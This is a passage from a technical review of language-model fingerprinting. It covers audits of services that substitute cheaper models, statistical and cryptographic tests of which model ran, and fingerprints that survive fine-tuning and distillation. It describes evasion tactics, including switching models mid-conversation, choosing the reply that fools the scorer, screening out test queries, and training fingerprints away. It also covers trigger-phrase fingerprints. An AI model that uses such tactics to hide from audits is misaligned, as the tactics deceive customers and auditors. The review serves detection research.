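| Updated model and original | 60.2% | 70.5% |
| Updated model and next weaker update | 51.5% | 56.5% |

Only the strength of the update changed in this experiment, so the update must have contributed to the differences. Modarres and colleagues acknowledge that a trace from a commercial service may come partly from the software that serves the model.

### Audits of services that host open models

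In 2025 Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that the answers from 11 of them were distributed differently from those produced by Meta's own weights, according to both Bruckner and Parikh. Their method, Model Equality Testing, tests whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance. A service can fail the test without using another model, because a hidden system prompt, a different setting or less precise weights can also change the answers.

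Bruckner compared 34 pairs of hosts that claimed to serve the same model. Ten pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner overstates this result by saying that these hosts differ more than two distinct models typically do, since 95% of pairs of different models also exceed this threshold. For example, GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI were 0.392 apart, less than the typical distance between different models. The strongest case was Llama 3.2 3B, whose answers from two hosts were 0.716 apart.

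Parikh's audit gives a better idea of how common substitution is. Parikh tested 96 endpoints, meaning one host's version of one model, covering 13 open models on OpenRouter. The answers from 92 of them matched the model that the host claimed to serve. Four did not:

| Claimed model | Best match | Rank of claimed model, of 94 | Parikh's conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91 | A different model |
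| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2 | Probably the right model with reasoning off |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5 | Unresolved |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4 | Unresolved |

The Maverick endpoint is the clearest case of substitution, because other evidence agrees with the fingerprint. In two of three replies, the endpoint identified itself as Google's Gemma 4. Self-descriptions are weak evidence on their own, and Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a DeepSeek model identified itself as ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. The billing is stronger evidence, because hosts charge by the token and different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. For three test messages, the endpoint billed for 20, 43 and 24 tokens, exactly as Gemma 4's own hosts did, while other Maverick hosts billed for 15, 40 and 21.

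The host told Parikh that it was serving Meta's official version of Maverick, but didn't address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts from its own records, and by 20 October it no longer listed the endpoint.

For Kimi K2.5, Parikh could test two possible causes of the mismatch by changing them. The endpoint charged for 19 more tokens than other hosts, probably because of a default system prompt. When Parikh sent a different system prompt, the surplus fell to one token but the answers still matched Kimi K2, so the default prompt doesn't explain the mismatch. When Parikh turned off reasoning at the other hosts, all three that gave usable answers also matched Kimi K2. So the reasoning setting is enough to produce the mismatch, although the endpoint might still have been serving the older model.

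The bills also reveal hidden text in services that run the right model. A one-line question was billed as 1,247 input tokens with Grok 4.7 and 12 with GPT-4o. Most of the surplus was the same text every time, but Parikh couldn't read it. Such text can mislead a strict test. Parikh cites another project, AgentProv, in which Model Equality Testing wrongly rejected 67% of genuine models that had an extra system prompt.

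Fingerprints can also cast doubt on who developed a model. The company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model, but Bruckner measured a distance of only 0.141 between it and Alibaba's open model Qwen3 235B, about the same as between two halves of one model's answers. Parikh found that the two models were each other's nearest match among the 94 models. These results would be expected if Palmyra X5 were a lightly modified copy of Qwen3, but they don't prove it, and training on Qwen3's outputs might have a similar effect.

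### Changing models during a conversation

In these audits, every question starts a new conversation, so they would miss a reseller that switches models only in long conversations. Tian studied resellers that serve the genuine model for the first four turns and a cheaper one afterwards. The customer's software resends the whole conversation with each message, so later turns contain more input tokens. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, the last four turns contained 79% of the input tokens, and the switch cut costs by 52% to 61%.

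The substitute is also harder to recognise after the switch, because it picks up the style of the earlier replies. Tian set a classifier of prose to allow about 5% false alarms and measured how often it noticed that a reply didn't come from the advertised model:

| Advertised model | Substitute | In the substitute's own conversation | After the switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 72% |
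| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | MiniMax M3 | 97% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87% | 54% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | MiniMax M3 | 68% | 45% |

The effect was large when the earlier replies came from Sonnet, but mostly small when they came from Sol. Training the classifier on conversations with a switch raised detection of DeepSeek after Sonnet to 83%. It didn't help with MiniMax, which wasn't in the training data.

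To find the cause, Tian kept the user's fifth message the same and changed only the earlier replies. On average, a history from the advertised model multiplied the classifier's odds for that model by about 680. Paraphrasing the history removed much of this effect. When a third model rewrote the history in its own style, the odds for the third model rose about sevenfold, or about threefold after Tian excluded paraphrases that might have lost content. DeepSeek, the substitute, wasn't just copying phrases, since only 1.3% of the eight-word sequences in its replies appeared in the history.

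This is good evidence that the style of the history contributes to the fingerprint. A second experiment was meant to vary style and content separately, but the models that rewrote the text failed to reproduce the intended styles, so Tian abandoned it.

Questions about random numbers avoid the problem of borrowed style, and they detected every substitute model, both before and after the switch. However, a long conversation also changes the answers of a model that has not been replaced. When Tian asked for a random digit, Gemma 3 27B chose 3 94% of the time in new conversations, but 7 77% of the time in long ones.

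When its threshold was set on new conversations, the random-number test wrongly flagged Sonnet in 28% of long conversations and Gemma in all of them. Its false-alarm rate was above 15% for five of the nine models. LLMmap's queries wrongly flagged models in 35% to 100% of long conversations, and Model Equality Testing wrongly rejected each of the nine models in at least 55% of trials.

A provider can also learn to spot unusual questions, although Bruckner argues that one-word questions look like ordinary traffic. Tian trained a simple classifier that recognised 98% of test questions from four types, including random numbers, while flagging only 1% of real users' requests. When the classifier had never seen a random-number question, it recognised only 4% of them, but one example was enough to correct this. Rewording questions therefore does little to hide them once a provider knows what type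 to look for.

### Comparing replies to the same history

In Tian's solution, called LINEUP, the investigator takes the full history of the conversation with the service at each turn and sends it to the official version of the advertised model several times. A classifier then scores how much each reply, including the service's, resembles the advertised model's writing. If the service is running the advertised model, its reply should be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of scores.

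With m official replies and no ties, the service's reply gets the value

u = (number of official replies with lower scores + V) / (m + 1)

where V is a random number between 0 and 1. For an honest service, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however good or bad the classifier is. The test combines several turns by calculating −2 Σ ln u, and with four turns it rejects the service if the total exceeds 15.5.

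Suppose there are four official replies and V is 0.5 each time. If the service's reply scores lowest on every turn, each u is 0.5/5 = 0.1 and the total is 18.4, so the service fails. If its reply scores higher than three of the four on every turn, each u is 0.7 and the total is 2.9, so it passes. A single turn is weak evidence, because even an honest service's reply has a one-in-five chance of scoring lowest.

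In tests with Sonnet and Sol, using four turns and four official replies per turn, LINEUP detected 81% of conversations with a substitute and wrongly rejected 5.6% of honest ones. Detection ranged from 57% when MiniMax replaced Sol to 97% when Luna or DeepSeek did. An audit cost about $0.45 for Sonnet and $0.12 for Sol.

LINEUP doesn't remove the borrowed style. In that analysis, it detected 82% of the substitutes, and an ordinary classifier detected 77% of the same substitutes when Tian calibrated it on honest conversations with the same model and settings. LINEUP's main advantage is that it doesn't need those conversations. Another version, which compares whole replies through their numerical representations instead of ranking one score, detected every substitute at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

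The method needs a trusted copy of the advertised model that answers at about the same time as the service being tested. In an earlier run, Tian collected the official replies two to four days late, and the test rejected 3 of 24 genuine Sonnet conversations. A reseller that knows the scoring method can also generate several replies and send the most convincing one. In a test on open models, choosing the best of eight replies reduced detection from 90% to 78%, but this did not work against the version that compares whole replies.

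### Proving which model ran

All these methods estimate how likely a match is. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system called FlashProve that uses cryptography instead. The provider first publishes a commitment to a particular model, which binds it to that model's weights. With each reply, it then sends a proof that the committed model produced that reply. These are zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing beyond the truth of the statement, so a provider could prove which model it ran without disclosing the weights.

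A proof doesn't depend on writing style or a reference set, and it has no ordinary false-alarm rate. Proofs for every reply would also expose a change of model during a conversation. But they need the provider's cooperation, whereas a customer can run a statistical test without telling anyone.

Provable inference also takes much more computation than ordinary inference. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the prototype handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 when running Llama 4 Maverick. This takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary use, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check.

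The guarantee also depends on the software. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that its protocol accepts only true statements, but doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. Another system, *NANOZK*, produces a separate proof for each layer of a model.

A customer can check the commitment to an open model, such as Maverick, against the published weights. If the model is secret, the proofs show only that the same sealed model produced every reply, so the customer has to trust the provider about its name and design.

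### From a model to its parts

None of these methods detects a layer type, an expert or any other part inside a model. Bruckner thinks that one-word answers reflect the tokenizer, the training text, later training and the software that chooses tokens, but the test measures only their combined effect. Looking up an identified model's design reveals its parts only if the match is right. Nvidia's Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B descends from Llama 3.3, but its one-word answers are closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model, so someone who guessed its architecture from the nearest match would look up the wrong family.

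Outsiders have had more success with components outside the model, because they can change some of those components. Tian changed the conversation's history, Parikh changed the system prompt and the reasoning setting, and both could then see whether the answers changed. Commercial services don't let users change a layer or an expert in the same way. A FlashProve proof can show that Maverick's weights produced a reply, but not which experts changed it.

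## What survives fine-tuning, merging and compression

The audits in the last section compared a service with reference copies of the models it might be running. If a developer modifies someone else's model before deploying it, the reference set contains the parent but not the modified copy. The investigator must then determine whether the copy still resembles its parent more than it resembles unrelated models.

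Developers compress models so that they need less memory and computation to run. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 or 8 instead of 16. Pruning removes individual weights or, in structured pruning, larger units such as neurons and layers.

### Why fine-tuning leaves traces

Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only a little. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the weights of Llama 2 7B with those of six public descendants using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. After 5 million tokens of further training, the similarity was 0.998, an angle of about 4 degrees. After 500 billion tokens, it was 0.53, or about 58 degrees.

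Fine-tuning also changes some behaviours more than others. A developer who fine-tunes a model on medical questions does not directly train its answers about favourite colours, so many of those answers may stay the same. A fingerprint is more likely to be lost if the new training covers the behaviour it measures. Merging weakens a fingerprint by mixing in weights from models that may never have had it.

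The number of training tokens only roughly predicts the damage. One of the six descendants, WizardMath, was trained on a further 1.8 billion tokens, yet its weights stayed closer to the parent's than those of the model trained on 5 million. The type of change also matters. Among image generators, LineagePrint traced nearly all the lightly changed descendants but almost none of the heavily restyled ones.

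### Copied layers in image classifiers

Transfer learning produces an especially simple kind of descendant. A developer copies most of the layers of a public "teacher" network, adds new final layers, and trains the resulting "student" on a small dataset. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes an early method that identifies the teacher using only the labels the student outputs.

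They start with an ordinary photograph, x. For each candidate teacher they then compute a second image, x′, for which the teacher's layers F give nearly the same output:

F(x′) ≈ F(x)

If the student contains F, its new final layers receive nearly the same input for both images, so it will usually give them the same label, even though the images can look completely different. The investigator sends many such pairs for each candidate and picks the candidate with the most matching labels, without needing to know what the labels mean.

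Chen and colleagues tested 126 students, built from seven teachers, six datasets and three sets of final layers. With 50 pairs per candidate, or 700 images in all, they identified every teacher correctly. Two of the teachers were AlexNets of the same design trained by different organisations, so the method can distinguish weights as well as architectures.

The method was less reliable when no candidate was the teacher. It wrongly identified a teacher for 5 of 18 students whose real teacher wasn't among the candidates, and for 5 of 36 networks trained from scratch. Matches can happen by chance, particularly when the student has few labels. For example, a student that sorts pictures into dogs and cats would match on half of all pairs by guessing.

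The main test used student models whose copied layers stayed frozen. Identification accuracy tended to fall as more of these layers were fine-tuned. Leaving out the last two blocks of the teacher's layers, instead of just the last one, reduced accuracy from 100% to 66%. The fingerprint weakened most for three teachers with batch normalisation, probably because batch-normalisation layers update their running averages on the new data.

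### Comparing the answers of parent and child

Language models rarely have a separate set of frozen layers to probe, so black-box tests compare their answers instead. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give two models the same random prompts and count how often they choose the same next token. No fixed level of agreement proves descent, so they also measure how often the suspected child agrees with unrelated control models. They report a match only if the child agrees with the candidate parent significantly more often than with every control.

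One method for identifying a model's parent was tested on over 600 public models with up to 4 billion parameters. Using 3,000 prompts, it found 80–90% of the true parent–child pairs, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were right. The true parent was the most similar model in 93% of cases in one of the two collections tested and 89% in the other.

More prompts found more of the true pairs but also produced more false matches. If a model agrees with a candidate on 33% of prompts and with the closest control on 30%, the gap is about 1.4 standard errors with 1,000 prompts and could easily be chance. With 3,000 prompts, it is about 2.5 standard errors, which passes the test. But the gap might come from similar training data, and more prompts make that kind of false match more likely.

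The results depend heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of reported matches that were correct fell to 55% on a collection of general-purpose models. It fell below 10% on a more varied collection, because the controls often had little in common with the specialised models being tested.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, get better results by looking for shared mistakes. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, where scholars infer which text someone copied from which by the variants they share. Zhang and colleagues give the parent multiple-choice questions and keep those on which it meets four conditions:

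- It chooses a wrong answer.
- It usually chooses the same answer when the options are in a different order.
- It prefers that answer by a clear margin.
- An unrelated model seldom chooses that answer.

The suspected child model is then given 40 of these questions, each repeated with the options in four different orders. Choosing the questions requires the parent's logits, but testing the child requires only its text output.

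In one illustration, Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version agreed on 39 of 40 chosen questions, while the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B agreed with Qwen2.5-7B on 10. With random questions, the two pairs agreed on 32 and 21 respectively.

The main test used 56 public models from seven families, which gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. The descendants included fine-tunes, merges and quantised models. The AUROC was 0.967, and the method detected 87.8% of related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of unrelated pairs. If 5% of suspected models were really descendants, about 82% of matches at that threshold would be correct.

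The method of Nikolić and colleagues had an AUROC of only 0.556 on the same models. Much of the difference came from the format of the prompts. Zhang and colleagues gave the base models plain text but put the chat models' prompts inside a template, which can add standing instructions. When every model received plain text, the older method's AUROC rose to 0.988, slightly above Stemma's 0.965. Stemma still detected more pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate. Its resistance to differences in prompt format is useful because an investigator can't always send plain text to a commercial chatbot.

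Similar training data could cause false matches in either test. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by using the order of the training data. A model tends to remember text from late in training better than text from early in training. They estimate the probability that a suspected child model assigns to each of the parent's training examples, then check whether those probabilities correlate with the order in which the parent was trained on them. Another model trained on the same text in a different random order shouldn't show this correlation.

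Researchers tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, for a correlation between the model's behaviour and the order of the original training data. In all but six cases, the correlation was so strong that it would occur by chance in at most about one in 100 million independent models. This is very strong evidence of descent from a particular training run, but the test requires a record of the training order, which outsiders seldom have.

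### Refusal directions

An investigator with white-box access can compare the hidden vectors inside two models. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use the vectors that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Despite the paper's title, their method does not measure outputs.

One fingerprinting method averages a model's hidden vectors at each layer over thousands of harmful prompts and subtracts the average for harmless ones. It scales each difference to length 1 and averages the results over the middle layers. This vector is the fingerprint, and the method compares two fingerprints by cosine similarity.

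They tested descendants of seven base models, which ranged from 2 to 70 billion parameters:

| Change | Similarity to the base model |
| --- | --- |
| Quantisation | 0.97–0.99 |
| LoRA | 0.80–0.96 |
| Other fine-tuning | 0.68–0.93 |
| Merging | 0.67–0.79 |

Xu and Sheng chose the descendants by popularity, so the test doesn't show how similarity depends on the amount of training. Their table shows that similarity doesn't stay above 0.9 after fine-tuning for every model, although their discussion says it does. A pruned Llama's similarity to other members of its family was much lower, at 0.29 to 0.34. Two models retrained to undo their safety training scored about 0.5, as expected when the new training targets the measured behaviour.

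In a separate test, the method assigned all 76 descendants to the correct family out of six. But this was a fairly easy test, because the base models differ so much in size that someone who can read their hidden vectors could tell many of them apart without a fingerprint.

Fingerprints from eight independently trained models had an average similarity below 0.01 in magnitude. This is better evidence, but it may have little to do with refusal, because each network's hidden dimensions are in an arbitrary order. Two unrelated models would probably score near zero even if they refused the same requests, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of only 0.01 or 0.02. A model derived from another scores high against it partly because it keeps the original's arrangement of dimensions along with its weights.

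Xu and Sheng also propose a version for models whose weights are secret. The owner would publish a short code computed from the fingerprint, with a zero-knowledge proof that the code came from the model. They haven't tested this version, and an investigator couldn't use it on a service whose provider refuses to take part.

### Trajectories through the layers

Tang and colleagues instead measure how each layer changes the hidden vector. Their method, TrFP, records three numbers at every layer for each of 200 prompts. If h(l) is the hidden vector before layer l, the first number is the relative size of the layer's change:

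ρ(l) = |h(l+1) − h(l)| / |h(l)|

For example, a layer that adds a vector of length 1 to one of length 5 has a ρ of 0.2. The second number is the difference between this ρ and the previous layer's, and the third is the total distance the hidden vector has moved from its starting point. All three depend only on lengths, so the order of the dimensions doesn't matter. Tang and colleagues then subtract each layer's average over the prompts, which removes patterns that appear for every prompt.

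They compared TrFP with five other white-box methods. PCS compares weights directly, and ICS compares combinations of weights that stay the same when someone reorders them. REEF, CREF and AttnDiff compare internal activity. The fine-tuned and pruned models in the table all descend from Llama 2 7B. The last two columns come from a separate test on the same seven model families that Zhang and colleagues used, with a match threshold of 0.5:

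| Method | 5 million tokens | 13 billion tokens | 700 billion tokens | Structured pruning | Unrelated models, average | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCS | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.03 | 0% |
| ICS | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.29–0.57 | 0.00 | 0% |
| REEF | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42–1.00 | 0.73 | 100% |
| CREF | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.69–1.00 | 0.69 | 98% |
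| AttnDiff | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 71% |
| TrFP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.25 | 0% |

A high score after heavy training means little if unrelated models score nearly as high. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports similarities of at least 0.9879 for pruned models, but unrelated models average 0.75 in the test by Tang and colleagues. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore too low for AttnDiff, and raising it would remove many of the false matches. No threshold would work perfectly for REEF. In a smaller test, which corrected a bias in REEF's formula, Qwen3-1.7B had a similarity of 0.674 to its instruction-tuned version but 0.685 to the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B.

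Part of the problem is CKA, the similarity measure that these three methods share. With 200 prompts and 8,192 dimensions, Tang and colleagues got a CKA of 0.976 for two sets of random numbers, while a corrected formula gave 0.001. Even with the correction, seven unrelated models had similarities between 0.61 and 0.80. The same architectures with random weights averaged 0.46, so training seems to make unrelated models more alike internally.

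TrFP recognised all 98 related pairs and rejected all 672 unrelated ones. Its near-perfect scores after heavy fine-tuning are harder to interpret, because they all come from descendants of Llama 2. On three other base models, quantisation lowered the similarity to an average of 0.88. It would be odd if rounding the weights generally changed a model more than training on 700 billion tokens, so the scores close to 1 may be peculiar to Llama 2. It is also strange that further fine-tuning of a pruned model raised its similarity from 0.91 to 0.9996, since this should not have brought it back to the original.

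Tang and colleagues compared one merged model with its three parents and found an average similarity of 0.81. But all three parents descend from Mistral 7B, and an unmerged relative might have scored just as high. The result is therefore better evidence of common ancestry than of merging.

### Trigger phrases and invented families

Older inserted fingerprints are secret trigger phrases with fixed replies. In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) instead train the model on more than 300 short texts about six invented people in two families. To test a suspected copy, they give it the first half of each text and measure how closely its continuation matches the real one. They do the same with texts that weren't in the training data, and the final score is the AUROC for separating the two groups.

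They inserted fingerprints into three models, then fine-tuned each with LoRA for two epochs, meaning two passes through the data. They used three datasets, Alpaca (52,000 examples), ShareGPT (6,000) and Dolly (15,000). IF-SFT and Chain&Hash are trigger-phrase methods, and the scores are in percent:

| Model | Method | Before | Alpaca | ShareGPT | Dolly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | IF-SFT | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
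| | Chain&Hash | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | KinGuard | 100 | 69 | 98 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | IF-SFT | 100 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 37.5 |
| | Chain&Hash | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| | KinGuard | 100 | 100 | 98 | 92 |
| Llama 3 8B | IF-SFT | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Chain&Hash | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | KinGuard | 100 | 81 | 80 | 73 |

Fine-tuning erased the trigger phrases from both Llama models, but the scores exaggerate KinGuard's advantage. For the older methods, the score is the share of triggers that still work, so a model without the fingerprint should score about 0. For KinGuard, guessing gives 50, and an unmarked Llama 2 scored 55. A KinGuard score of 62 is therefore close to what a model without the fingerprint would get. The comparison checked only that one unmarked model for false matches, which isn't enough to estimate a false-alarm rate.

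Xu and colleagues merged a Llama 2 model marked with KinGuard with WizardMath, using four merging methods and several proportions. KinGuard's score stayed near 100%, while the trigger phrases quickly disappeared.

An inserted fingerprint, unlike an inherited one, can distinguish copies that start out identical. *Prompt2Fingerprint* describes a generator that turns a written description of a trigger and reply into LoRA weights, so a developer could mark each customer's copy without training it separately.

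Researchers can also search for triggers that already work on a released model, without changing its weights. *SIF* (Zhao, Lou and Zheng, 2026) makes small changes to a picture so that a model describing it favours words from a secret list. On the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B, the reported detection score was 0.89 after 8-bit quantisation, 0.49 after 4-bit quantisation, and between 0.31 and 0.67 after full fine-tuning on various datasets. Seven earlier methods scored lower in all of these tests, and some fell to zero. Fingerprints that depend on a precisely adjusted input therefore seem much more sensitive to compression than the refusal direction, which is averaged over thousands of prompts.

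### Light tests and heavy retraining

Two epochs of LoRA on Alpaca are a very light test. Even at 200 tokens per example, they would total about 21 million tokens. Code Llama, one of the Llama 2 descendants in the trajectory test, was trained on a further 500 billion, about 24,000 times as many. Full fine-tuning can also change every weight independently, which LoRA can't.

Such light tests are still common. The fine-tuning tests in *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) use one to three epochs on ordinary instruction datasets and about 38,000 examples from a maths dataset. The paper's compression tests remove 20% or 50% of the weights, or quantise them to 8 or 4 bits. These are reasonable tests of what a casual user might do to a model, but they don't show what would happen if a company spent months retraining it.

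Inserted fingerprints may not survive fine-tuning, since 15,000 examples were enough to bring KinGuard's score on Llama 2 close to that of an unmarked model. Nikolić and colleagues also warn that heavy fine-tuning could make a model too different from its parent for their test to link the two. Nvidia's Nemotron may be an example, since Bruckner's test placed it nearer to Qwen than to its ancestor, Llama.

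A more informative test would measure every fingerprint on copies of a model saved throughout a long training run, and on a fresh set of unrelated models, to show how quickly each method fails. Existing tests mostly compare public models that differ in data, learning rate and type of training as well as amount of training. Modarres and colleagues varied only the strength of a LoRA update, but they tested whether prose distinguishes the versions, not whether it reveals their common parent.

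### Deliberate removal

Most of these tests assume that nobody is trying to hide the model's origin. Zhang et al. and Nikolić et al. both exclude such attempts, and Xu and Sheng haven't tested their fingerprint against an attack designed to defeat it.

Tang and colleagues tested TrFP on two models against a simulated attacker who knew how the method works but not the owner's private prompts. The attacker trained each model to look unlike its parent while keeping its abilities. The attack succeeded completely on the attacker's own prompts. On the private prompts, similarity stayed above the threshold of 0.5, and stronger attacks mostly damaged the model. This is encouraging, but the test covered only 1,000 steps of LoRA training, and the result depends on the prompts remaining secret.

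A provider may also be able to hide a fingerprint without changing the weights. Zhao and colleagues show that a system can screen for oddly worded queries or unusual answers and replace the suspicious answers with another model's. Their own fingerprint uses normal-looking questions and answers for this reason. But a provider who has seen one example of a test may recognise the rest, as Tian found with random-number questions. A failed match is therefore weak evidence that a model is original, particularly if the provider has reason to hide where it came from.

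### From ancestry to a component

A surviving fingerprint is evidence that two models share an ancestor, but the descendant may have lost many of the ancestor's parts. One pruned Llama model in the trajectory test had 1.3 billion parameters, less than a fifth of the original number, yet its similarity to its parent was still 0.88. An investigator who saw only that score couldn't tell which neurons or layers remained.

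To draw a conclusion about a component, an investigator would need to know that the component causes the trace and that the descendant has kept it unchanged. The teacher-model test comes close to meeting these conditions because Chen and colleagues compute their image pairs from the copied layers themselves. A high match rate is direct evidence that the student contains those layers or very similar ones, but the false matches show that it isn't proof.

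For language models, the clearest case is the subspace signature of the final matrix, W, which survives any fine-tuning that doesn't change W. The signature can therefore show that a descendant model still uses its ancestor's W.

Researchers could look for similar links by fine-tuning one group of layers at a time and freezing the rest. If a fingerprint disappeared only when a certain group changed, and returned when they restored that group's original weights, the group would be necessary for the fingerprint. Finding the fingerprint in an unknown descendant would then be evidence about those layers as well as the model's ancestry.

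## What survives distillation

A distilled student may share neither weights nor architecture with its teacher, whereas a fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights. The student usually trains on text the teacher generated, so only behaviour can carry over.

Distillation makes components harder to identify because a trace that passes into a student with a different architecture is good evidence of the teacher but poor evidence of the architecture. For example, DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture of experts, but DeepSeek distilled it into six smaller Qwen and Llama models that have no experts. Suppose that all seven models share a habit found in no others, and that an investigator is equally likely to encounter any of the seven. An investigator who observes the habit can conclude that the model is R1 or one of its students, but the chance that it contains experts is only one in seven.

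These six students inherited their weights from Qwen and Llama rather than R1. A test based on shared mistakes might therefore link one of them to Qwen while its reasoning reads like R1's. Only the link to Qwen would be evidence of where its layers came from.

### Finding the teacher

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, try to work out which teacher a student learned from. They have each candidate teacher answer the same prompts, then measure how well the student predicts the answers. The raw result is misleading because some teachers write text that almost any model can predict. They therefore compare the student with a reference model, ideally the same model before distillation:

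score = ℓ(reference) − ℓ(student)

ℓ is the student's average negative log-probability per token on a teacher's answers, so a lower ℓ means better prediction. Suppose distillation reduces ℓ from 1.0 to 0.9 for teacher A's answers and from 2.0 to 1.5 for teacher B's. The student still predicts A's answers better, but B is the more likely teacher because its score, the reduction in ℓ, is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for A.

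In a controlled experiment, three teachers were distilled into four small models using two sets of prompts, and the 19 students that improved were kept. The method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students, while raw predictions picked the right one for only two. One of the teachers, GPT-OSS-120B, is a mixture of experts and none of the students are, so its trace doesn't depend on the student having experts. In a test with one small student, training on 32 examples left enough of a trace to identify each of the three teachers.

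The method also picked R1 out of ten candidates as the teacher of all seven public R1 students tested. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method didn't identify R1 for any of them. This is a serious limitation, because many commercial models hide their full reasoning.

It is harder to tell whether any of the candidates was the teacher. When the true teacher was missing from the list, the method falsely named a teacher for none of the 19 students if other students of that teacher were used to help set the threshold, and for 5 if they weren't. The method also needs the student's log-probabilities and a suitable earlier model, which outsiders often can't get for a commercial service.

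Some inherited traces are simple. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models often used unusual characters, such as typographic symbols that aren't on an ordinary keyboard. Four students trained on o1's answers all came to favour text with those characters over the same text with plain codes in their place. The effect was between 0.057 and 0.073 on the scale above, compared with at most 0.037 for nine models that probably hadn't learned from o1. A preference for certain characters can identify a teacher, but there is no reason to think it depends on a particular type of layer.

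Inserted patterns can also pass between architectures. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a test for whether a model was trained by a teacher whose text contains a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in its choice of words. The experiments included students with 24 architectures from six families. At one strict threshold, the test detected 45% of students, while an older method detected 1.3%. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu and Robey (2026) choose the teacher's words so that the pattern will be easy to detect in a student. They use a stand-in model to predict what a student will learn, and the method works even when they don't know the student's architecture. This helps the teacher's owner, but it also means that the pattern can't reveal the student's architecture.

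### Do routing habits transfer?

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Leave It to the Experts* that distillation passes on a teacher's "structural habits" as well as its answers, including which experts it uses for which inputs. If so, a student's behaviour might contain information about its teacher's internal workings.

An outsider can't see the routing inside a closed model, and many models have no experts to route to. Shadow-MoE therefore trains a proxy, a mixture-of-experts model that imitates the target model, and measures the routing inside the proxy. The proxy for R1 was Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers to 280 prompts.

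They compute two measures from the last layer that has experts:

- Specialisation is each expert's share of the router's choices within a subject, such as maths or code.
- Collaboration is how often each pair of experts runs on the same input, scaled so that the figures for all pairs add up to 1.

Experts have arbitrary numbers, so expert 1 in one model may do the job of expert 2 in another. Before comparing two models, Li and colleagues therefore try to renumber one model's experts to match the other's as closely as possible. For specialisation, the distance is

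d = minimum over renumberings of the average, over subjects, of W(teacher's shares, student's shares)

W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. With two experts, it is just the share that has to move from one expert to the other. For example:

| | Maths: experts 1 and 2 | Code: experts 1 and 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
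| Teacher's proxy | 90%, 10% | 20%, 80% |
| Student | 15%, 85% | 75%, 25% |
| Teacher's proxy, renumbered | 10%, 90% | 80%, 20% |

With the experts' original numbering, 0.75 of the total has to move for maths and 0.55 for code, an average of 0.65. After renumbering, only 0.05 has to move for each, so the distance is 0.05. The same renumbering has to apply to every subject. If a student sent 90% of both maths and code to expert 1, the distance would be at least 0.35, because the student wouldn't separate the subjects as the teacher's proxy does.

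The printed distance still depends on how the experts are numbered when there are more than two, because it treats experts 1 and 3 as further apart than experts 1 and 2. For one subject, shares of 50%, 50% and 0% are 0.1 away from shares of 60%, 40% and 0%. Renumbering the second model's experts so that its shares are 60%, 0% and 40% raises the smallest possible distance to 0.2, although the model itself has not changed. This probably matters little in the main test, because the two students in each comparison started from the same model and so had the same numbering.

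### The results for nine pairs

For each of nine datasets, Li and colleagues trained two copies of OLMoE-1B-7B, one with distillation from R1 and one without. The test was to say which copy in each pair had learned from R1. In one version they compared R1's proxy with the students' own routing. In the other they used only the students' text and built a proxy for each student too. The table shows how many pairs each method got right, including an existing classifier that recognises a model's writing style:

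| Subject | Pairs | Shadow-MoE, students' routing | Shadow-MoE, text only | Style classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
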